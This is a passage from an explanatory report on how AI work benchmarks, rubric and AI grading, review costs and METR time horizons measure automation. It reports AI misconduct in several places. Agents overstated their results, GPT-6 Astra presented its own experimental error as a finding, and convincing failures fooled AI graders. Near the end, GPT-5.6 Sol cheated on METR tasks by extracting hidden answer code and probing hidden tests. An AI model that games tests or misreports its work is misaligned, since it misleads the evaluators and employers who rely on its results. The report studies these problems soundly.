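These differences make it a mistake to average the two scores or treat either as the correct one. A high GDPval score is evidence that experts often like a model's office documents at least as much as a colleague's, while a high RLI score is evidence that a client could commission a whole design or media project from a model and use the result. Epoch AI expects progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but considers their tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could automate whole professions.

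Hong (2026) describes a later and stricter comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

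## Scoring with rubrics and AI graders

Expert comparison is slow and expensive. Grading one model on GDPval takes about a year of full-time work, at more than an hour per comparison. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ran eight AI systems eight times on each of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. At GDPval's pace, one expert would need about 15 years to grade the 30,720 results.

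Human grades are also hard to repeat, because experts often disagree and an evaluator who tests a new model a year later may have to recruit different people. Many newer benchmarks therefore use a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write once. A program or an AI grader then checks each deliverable against the rubric.

### A rubric for a fund report

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 130 tasks created by professionals in healthcare and finance. In one, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund. The AI agent has to review 13 files and write a short memo about anything that should stop the reports from going out that day.

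The reports overstate the value of a holding a hundredfold, at $26 million instead of about $260,000, because somebody entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand. A screenshot in the files gives the currency as "ZAr" (cents), while an email gives it as "ZAR" (rand).

The rubric has 20 criteria, and the memo either meets each one or doesn't. For example, the memo must:

- identify that the price is in cents
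- put the overstatement at between $25.5 million and $25.9 million
- recommend holding the reports until someone corrects the figure
- treat typing in prices by hand as a weakness in the firm's controls
- avoid raising a false alarm about another share, whose price is correct.

The final criterion is a prohibition. Without prohibitions, an agent could do well by listing every problem it could think of.

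The AI grader, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, opens the files, recalculates values where necessary and gives evidence for each verdict. It is instructed not to accept the other agent's claims about what a file contains.

GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It missed the price in cents, an error nearly 200 times as large, and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay. A memo that failed only the first three criteria above would score 17 out of 20, or 85%, even though it missed the most important problem.

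### Average score and full pass rate

Suppose a rubric has *K* criteria, and let *g* be 1 for each criterion the deliverable meets and 0 for each one it does not. Then:

Rubric score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

The average rubric score is the mean of the task scores. The full pass rate is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1.

Finley and colleagues rank systems by full pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, fully passing 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. If passing required meeting only 90% of the criteria, those rates would be 62.4% and 58.3%. But a lower threshold doesn't account for which criteria the system missed. An agent could find the $25.7 million error and still advise sending the reports uncorrected once someone confirms the currency. If that were its only failure, it would pass at a 95% threshold.

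Full pass rates depend heavily on rubric length. A system that meets each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would fully pass 89% of tasks with four criteria, 22% of tasks with 50, and 1% of tasks with 150. APEX-Agents averages about four criteria per task, DAYJOB's typical rubric has about 50, and *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, averages 150.

Systems tend to meet or miss a task's criteria together, partly because one wrong figure can make several answers wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight systems that Vidgen and colleagues tested, met 39.5% of the criteria on average. If every task had four criteria and the system met each one independently at that rate, it would have fully passed only about 2% of tasks, but it passed 24.0%. Some tasks have only one criterion, which also raises the share of tasks fully passed.

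Even a full pass rate is a poor measure of reliability. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% on all eight. Scores have risen a lot since January, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an updated version of the test.

Benchmark designers have tried several ways to make important criteria count for more. *BankerToolBench* gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, but this has little effect in a long rubric. If 150 criteria have an average weight of 4, failing a critical criterion with a weight of 10 lowers the score by less than 2%. Vidgen and colleagues include only essential requirements.

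Sun and colleagues often use a gate, a condition that the deliverable must meet to score anything at all. In one machining task in Agents' Last Exam, the score is zero if the cutting tool would collide with something. Otherwise, a program compares the finished part's surface with a reference:

Score = 0.7 × (share within 0.3 mm) + 0.3 × (share within 2 mm)

A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 90% within 2 mm would score 69%, or zero if there was a collision. Scoring a collision as zero is closer to how a factory would judge the work than deducting a few points.

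### How below 1% became 59.3%

Two published figures for Agents' Last Exam use different measures, tasks and systems, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of progress. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues reported an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tasks. In September, OpenAI listed a score of 59.3% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

OpenAI's results table labels another benchmark's figure a "partial score" but doesn't label its *Agents' Last Exam* figure that way. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam* shows that Astra's 59.3% is an average score that includes partial credit, and that its full pass rate was 34.2%. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the research centre that co-leads the benchmark, supports this reading. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol an average score of 53.6, which matches OpenAI's figure, and a full pass rate of 30.6%.

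| Result | Measure | Tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.3% | Average score | All 152 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 34.2% | Full pass rate | All 152 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 10.5% | Full pass rate | 38 hardest | GPT-6 Astra |
| About 0.7% | Full pass rate | 38 hardest | Average of the main systems tested in June |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Astra completed four of the 38 hardest tasks. In June, four of the main systems had completed one each and the others none. That is real progress, but much less than a rise from below 1% to 59.3% would suggest.

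Astra's 59.3% combines 52 completed tasks with 100 incomplete ones, on which it averaged about 38%. Incomplete work is more useful on some tasks than on others. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate plastic filling a mould and report the pressures and times. It scored 48%, but it had estimated some of the values instead of taking them from the simulation. An engineer would have to find out which values were estimates before using any of them.

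The choice of measure can also change how models compare. Of the 122 tasks on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed 30.3% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash 29.5%. But MiniMax earned much more partial credit, so its average score was 58.9%, compared with 48.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra has since achieved the highest full pass rate on this version, 47.5%.

Full pass rate is closer to economic task coverage because the coverage formula gives no credit for partly completed tasks. But full pass rate can be too strict, since a client might accept work that misses a minor criterion.

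### Checking one criterion at a time

An ordinary program is the most repeatable grader. Sun and colleagues use code alone to score 93.2% of the task types whose scoring code they have released. They reject any task whose only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks right. One reason is that AI graders change between releases, which could reorder the leaderboard without any change in the work. They also think general questions about quality are too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work.

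This policy limits what the benchmark can measure. An expert can't submit a task like "Design an RPG game with monsters", because there is no reference to compare the result with. A task to reproduce an existing game is acceptable. Game designers spend much of their time designing new games, so a score based on reproducing existing ones may be a poor measure of how much of their job AI can do.

When Sun and colleagues do need an AI grader, they ask it narrow questions. For example, they ask whether an orange circle appears in the corner of a game window, because the circle shows that the agent used the right software.

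AI graders can be very accurate on narrow questions. Vidgen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check each criterion separately, and it matched experts' verdicts 98.5% of the time in a sample of 747. A grader that marked every criterion as failed would have matched only 72%.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the top system on the leaderboard, so it might have graded its own work too leniently. It wrongly passed its own work only once in the sample, in line with its error rate for other systems, but the sample was small. DAYJOB raises the same concern, since its grader and leading system are both Claude models. However, the leading system, Opus 5.5, also came first on the original Agents' Last Exam, where code does most of the grading, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain its whole lead on DAYJOB.

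### Judging whole deliverables

Judging overall quality is harder. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental AI grader, based on GPT-5, to compare GDPval deliverables the way their experts did. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because random choices would produce about 50% agreement. The AI grader's agreement with experts exceeded that level by about three quarters as much as the experts' agreement with each other did. In the simple model from the previous section, an expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time, and the AI grader would pick it about 74% of the time.

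A grader's random errors average out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference does not. The AI grader agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from AI grading because of limitations such as the grader having no internet access, running only Python programs and struggling with sounds other than speech. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

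GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses an AI grader for a different comparison. Models attempt GDPval's public tasks, and the grader compares one model's deliverable with another's instead of with the human expert's. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, then:

Chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

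On GDPval-AA, a 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons between the two. Only the difference between ratings matters, so GDPval-AA is useful for ranking models. A rating does not show how much work a model can do to a professional standard, because even the top-ranked model could produce only work that a client would reject.

### An AI grader that overestimated newer models

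The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI grader could replace human graders on the Remote Labor Index. It built an agent that opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center calibrated the agent by choosing a single threshold that made its overall pass rate for four older models match the human graders' rate. It then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

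| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If these are percentages of all 240 projects, people accepted 15 projects from GPT-5.5 and the AI grader accepted 43. For Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 and the AI grader accepted 45.

The likely explanation is that newer models' failures look more like finished work. A grader could reject most early work without looking closely, but GPT-5.5's faked picture of a bathroom, described in the previous section, would fool any grader that didn't open the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are weakest at operating professional software, so the AI grader shares the limitations of the system it grades. A threshold based on older models can't correct for this, because those models rarely produced such convincing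 failures.

The newer models may have added to the problem by revising each deliverable to satisfy an AI critic. This improves the work, but the faults that remain are likely to be ones an AI grader can't detect.

### Ranking models and estimating coverage

Despite these errors, the AI grader's results had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, and the grader put both newer models far above the older ones. This is good evidence that AI graders can detect large improvements, though the experiment involved only six models. AI graders are less reliable for measuring small differences. People accepted five more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the AI grader accepted only two more.

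Let *h* be the share of projects that people would accept. The AI grader accepts a share *s* of the good work and a share *f* of the bad work, so:

AI grader's pass rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Assuming the grader accepts all good work, *f* was about 12% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Opus 4.8, but close to zero for the older models. An AI grader can rank models fairly if *f* is similar for all of them. To estimate coverage, evaluators also need to know the value of *f*, and for a new model this requires people to grade some of the model's work.

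False passes inflate measured coverage most when AI rarely succeeds. If a grader passes 12% of failed work, a true success rate of 6% is measured as 17%, and a true rate of 80% as 82%. If an AI grader with the same false-pass rate had produced Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, people would have accepted about 33% of the work.

Evaluators could avoid much of the human work by having people check only the projects that the AI grader accepts, which for GPT-5.5 would mean 43 projects instead of 240. That would remove the false passes, but people would also need to check a sample of the rejected projects for good work that was wrongly rejected.

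## How good the work must be, and what checking it costs

A coverage score counts a task once the AI's work meets a standard, and evaluators have chosen quite different standards. For the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. MIT FutureTech's raters also judged whether it was as good as an average worker's. GDPval's graders compare the AI's work with that of highly experienced experts, who are probably better than most people in their occupations.

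The choice of quality standard can double a model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human expert's and asked other experts how bad they were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. In the 23% mentioned earlier, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but worse than the human's.

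GPT-5 beat the expert 39% of the time. Of the deliverables that experts rated again, 71% were at least usable. If the same share of GPT-5's other deliverables were usable, then about 82% of all its work was. An evaluator could therefore report either 39% or 82% for the same work, depending on whether the standard is beating the expert or being usable.

For economic task coverage, acceptable work seems closer to the right standard than expert work. Employers pay for much work that a senior expert would have done better, so a system that can do such work acceptably is doing economically valuable tasks. Comparing AI with experts is more useful for finding out whether it could improve on the best work available.

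### Twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which the human comparison group mostly couldn't do the task, although evaluators usually assume that such groups can. Mercor, which sells evaluations of this kind, hired 12 junior accountants to complete four month-end closes, the routine in which a company settles its accounts for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

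The accountants averaged about 37%, with results on individual tasks ranging from zero to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

The 12 accountants were all licensed and had about five and a half years' experience on average. But the tasks were simplified versions of ones that Mercor had designed to make AI models fail, with easily missed requirements that built on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin the score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

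Companies close their books every month, so the 37% probably reflects the study's conditions more than accountants' ability. In an office, accountants would know the company's accounts from previous months, could ask a colleague about an odd figure, and would usually have a supervisor look over the result. The study gave them none of this help. Barton says the tasks tested what models are best at, such as following detailed instructions, and left out work like talking to clients.

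The result is still strong evidence that AI can beat qualified people at a well-specified accounting task. It also shows how much a model's apparent ability depends on the human baseline. A model that scored 50% on these tasks would seem superhuman compared with the 12 accountants, but mediocre if judged against a perfect score.

Barton also reports that each criterion met cost $0.21 with Claude and $10.35 with an accountant, a 49-fold difference. Part of this gap comes from the accountants' low scores, because their wages are divided among fewer successes. If they had met every criterion in the same time, each would have cost roughly $3.80, or 18 times as much as with Claude. Neither figure appears to include the cost of checking the work, which matters a great deal to an employer who can't know in advance that the model will score 100%.

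### The time spent on review

OpenAI announced GDPval with the claim that leading models could do its tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this counts only the model's time. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what would happen if an expert reviewed each deliverable and did the task from scratch whenever the model's version wasn't good enough. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and *w* the model's win rate. Then:

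Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On GDPval's public tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average and review takes 109. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, so it takes about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate is 39%. The expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes out of 404, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast instead of 90 times. The cost per task falls from $361 to about $307.

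The model saves time only if the expected time is less than *H*, which requires:

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

Below that win rate, the expert would finish sooner by ignoring the model. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. Even if a model always won, each task would still take 113.5 minutes because the expert reviews everything, so the work would go only about 3.6 times as fast. Review time also limits the speed-up from GPT-5's successors. GPT-5.4, which wins or ties 83% of the time, would make the work about 2.2 times as fast if it took as long as GPT-5, and even an instant, perfect model would make it only 3.7 times as fast.

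Review time therefore sets the limit on the gain from a very good model, but the 109-minute figure is debatable. Graders took that long to compare deliverables for a task they had never seen before. A manager who already knows the project might need much less.

Using the win rate as the chance that the expert accepts the work is harder to defend. If ties are ignored, a colleague exactly as good as the expert would win half the comparisons, so under the formula the employer would redo half of that colleague's work. The table shows how GPT-5's speed-up changes under other assumptions.

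| Assumption | Speed-up with GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.12 |
| The expert's own work needs the same review | 1.2 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.3 |
| The expert redoes only bad or catastrophic work | 2.2 |
| Every failed draft is trivial to fix | 3.6 |

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the review of human work, which is common in these occupations, and the possibility that the human's work is also unsatisfactory. The experts reported their own working times, though reviewers checked them. The wages are medians for each occupation, which probably understates what such experienced people cost.

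Lijo reasonably treats 1.12 to 3.56 as the narrowest range that GDPval's data can support for this workflow, because nobody measured how long experts take to fix a failed draft. The published figure of 1.12 is the bottom of the range and is based on the assumption that a draft with one wrong paragraph saves no time.

### Asking the model to try again

Instead of redoing a failed task, the expert could ask the model for another attempt. If the expert allows *n* attempts before taking over, the expected time is:

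(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The first part is the time spent generating and reviewing attempts, and the second is the time the expert spends on tasks where every attempt fails. With no limit on attempts, the total approaches (M + R) / w, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.39 times.

| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One attempt, then redo | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
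| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Retrying GPT-4o until it succeeds would more than double the time the work takes, because the expert spends 109 minutes checking each failed attempt.

Patwardhan and colleagues think these figures understate how much the models help, because an expert would normally tell the model what was wrong, which should improve the next attempt, and would review it faster the second time. But the figures also apply the average win rate to every attempt on every task, which can greatly overstate the benefit. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second attempt then never helps, and an expert who allows two attempts before taking over spends an average of 429 minutes per task, more than the 404 needed without AI. Retrying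 is worthwhile when failures are partly random, or when the expert's comments help the model fix them.

### The price of a rare, serious error

The cost model treats all failures alike, though some cause losses far greater than the cost of redoing the task. About 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost their comparisons were catastrophic. If GPT-5 loses 61% of comparisons, about 1.8% of all its deliverables are catastrophic, or one in 55.

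GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, or $54, per task. If the expert's review misses all of the catastrophic errors, which occur in 1.8% of tasks, they cancel this saving when each does about $3,000 of damage ($54 / 1.8%), or 40 hours of work, on top of the cost of redoing the task. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, while an insulting email to a customer might cost less. If the review catches nine out of ten of these errors, the damage would have to be ten times as large to cancel the saving.

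Whether review is worth paying for depends on how much a catastrophic error would cost. On the same figures, an employer would pay for 55 reviews at $86 each, about $4,700, for each catastrophic error in the work. If such an error would cost $100,000, review is cheap by comparison. If the worst outcome is a few hours of apologising, an employer might sensibly skip review and accept some bad work. These calculations are rough, because the 3% is an approximate share of ratings and Patwardhan and colleagues did not estimate what the errors would cost.

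Lijo applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made about 24 more errors per hundred tasks, so AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, and for most consulting clients it surely takes longer.

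### When the checker misses things

GDPval's cost model also assumes that review catches every failure. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a more realistic formula, in which the worker redoes the task only if the AI was wrong and the worker noticed:

Expected cost = AI cost + checking cost + P(AI is wrong) × P(checker notices) × cost of doing the task

More thorough checking is more likely to catch errors, but it costs more. A quick look finds the obvious mistakes, while finding subtler ones may require repeating the calculation or consulting a specialist.

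A careless checker looks more productive under this formula. If GDPval's experts noticed only half of GPT-5's failures in the same 109 minutes, they would redo fewer tasks and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.7. But about 30% of the work they sent out would be failures they had missed. A study that measured only their time would show an improvement.

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust by having one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review short financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong one. The reviewer found every error when told the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single reviewer model that had been told what checks and errors cost, so it is weak evidence of how people behave,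 but many companies now use one model to check another.

People also have limited time to check AI output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which people checked it more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. The paper also notes that a team can't review more code just because its AI agents produce more. A firm that doubles its AI output without hiring reviewers has to check a smaller share of it or let unreviewed work pile up.

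Better models do not necessarily make checking quicker. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about scientific research, argues that checking time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and what happens if the work is wrong. A more capable model can help with checking, but it can also lead researchers into fields they know less about. In the five-task economy, a bookkeeper can check the AI's books against a bank statement fairly quickly, but a lawyer checking a contract with an unfamiliar clause may have to redo most of the research.

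### Why 65% can still be a failure

Epoch AI has tested models against the standard it sets for its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, which use tasks the organisation regularly does. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

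Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the rubric's criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model, and no model reliably met that standard. Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. The newer models in Hong's November follow-up also fell short of the standard.

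This test is more demanding than GDPval because the models had to find the context themselves and satisfy a particular employer's taste. It is also small, and some of its criteria may be harsh. A new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask would presumably miss some of them too.

The value of a partly successful deliverable depends on how hard it is to find and fix the rest, so the 65% does not mean that AI saves 65% of the time. Suppose a bookkeeper needs 20 hours to enter a company's invoices, and each invoice takes about as long. If an AI system enters 65% of them correctly and lists the others as unreadable, the bookkeeper has about 7 hours of work left. If the system enters all of them but gets 35% wrong, with nothing to show which, the bookkeeper has to check every invoice, which could take as long as starting again.

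Some failures on Epoch AI's tasks would take more work to fix than others. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style and made a chart cluttered with too much information. A designer could see the problem at a glance and might be able to reuse the data. GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have to spot the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

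The employer can't rely on the AI's own account of how well it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

A small improvement in quality can make a large difference when a model's work is already close to the required standard. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Results on the remaining 11 tasks therefore understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

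### Succeeding every time

A system that usually gets a chart right is good enough if someone will look at the chart anyway. An employer who wants to stop checking needs to know how often the system fails and whether the failures are predictable. A success rate of 90% could mean that the system always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten, or that it succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. The employer could hand over nine of the tasks completely in the first case, but somebody would have to check all ten in the second.

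Repeated attempts help distinguish these cases. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks that use Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, three of the five failures were on the unsolved task, which a team could give to a person. The other two were on one or two tasks, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. If it had failed at random in 8% of runs, it would have solved only about 16 every time.

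That is much more consistent than Gemini 3 Flash's record on APEX-Agents, where the model passed every time on little more than a third of the tasks it passed at least once. The comparison shows that an employer can't tell which tasks are safe to hand over from an average success rate, or from the 50% and 80% thresholds used for time horizons. Because the two tests differ in their tasks and models, their results don't show that programming is generally safer to automate. Reliability matters even more when one task depends on another, because errors can compound across a job.

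Even perfect results over a few runs are weak evidence of reliability. A system that passes three out of three runs could still fail more than 60% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Selecting the tasks with the best results makes the evidence even weaker. In Lijo's example, a system succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and an evaluator tries each task ten times. By luck, the system will succeed at least nine times on about 38% of the tasks, and it will appear to be 93% reliable on those. Testing those tasks again would bring the figure back to about 80%.

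Lijo also calculates how much evidence an employer needs before it stops reviewing the system's drafts. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing one loses the employer ten hours. Checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts contain errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the employer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

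For tasks as long as GDPval's, which take 109 minutes each to review, those checks would take about 640 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who started when Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026 would finish in late December, more than a month after its successor came out.

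## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

AI systems have generally been more reliable on short tasks than on long ones. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, used this pattern to measure capability. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours.

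The two hours describe how difficult the task is, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The original 170 tasks came from three sets. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes RE-Bench as research engineering in machine learning, HCAST as more general software work, and SWAA as small tasks in operating software. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

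METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead.

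Each model then attempts every task several times, currently six, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve. Then:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Suppose a model attempts many tasks of five different lengths, with these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
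|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 16 hours | 10% | 1 to 9 |

The 50% horizon is one hour. The odds of success fall to a third each time the task gets four times as long, so 4ᵏ = 3 and *k* is about 0.79. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 10 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore an hour if an employer needs a 50% success rate, and about 10 minutes if the employer needs 80%.

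Real models show similar gaps. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task, 26% for an eight-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour one. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's short description presents it that way.

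*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a task takes a person. The 80% horizon would then always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. This is close to correct for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for its 50% and 80% horizons as about 55 and 20 minutes, and the pattern predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, well above the actual 25.

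METR's more detailed results for GPT-5 suggest why. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from a constant risk per minute, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Some two-hour tasks were evidently much harder for GPT-5 than others, for reasons unrelated to their length.

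### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. They calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

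METR released an expanded set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for a trend combining measurements from the old and new sets, slightly less than the original seven months. The published horizons have recently grown much faster than this long-run average.

| Model | METR published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | About 55 minutes |
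| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figures come from different versions of the task set, so the table is only a rough guide to the pace. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

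In September the Chinese business site Huxiu had already reported a lower figure for Astra, saying it could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80% (Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026)). METR's public list of horizons does not support this, as its latest addition dates from May, four months before Astra came out. The 12 hours matches METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, so the older model's result may have been misattributed to Astra.

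The work-week figure is more plausible. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would mean doubling about every four months, which is close to the reported trend.

### Running out of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. When METR launched it, METR acknowledged that there were relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. If a model completes nearly every task, the data contain little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

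*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally, partly because there are few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable.

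The November update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help, but the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Timing several experts on a month-long task would be slow and expensive, and some would probably give up. As horizons grow, they will depend more on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

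Cheating also makes long horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR said its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

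An employer would probably count a run as a failure if the model cheated to pass the tests, since the resulting program may not work. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so counting every such run as a failure can understate its ability.

### Why use hours

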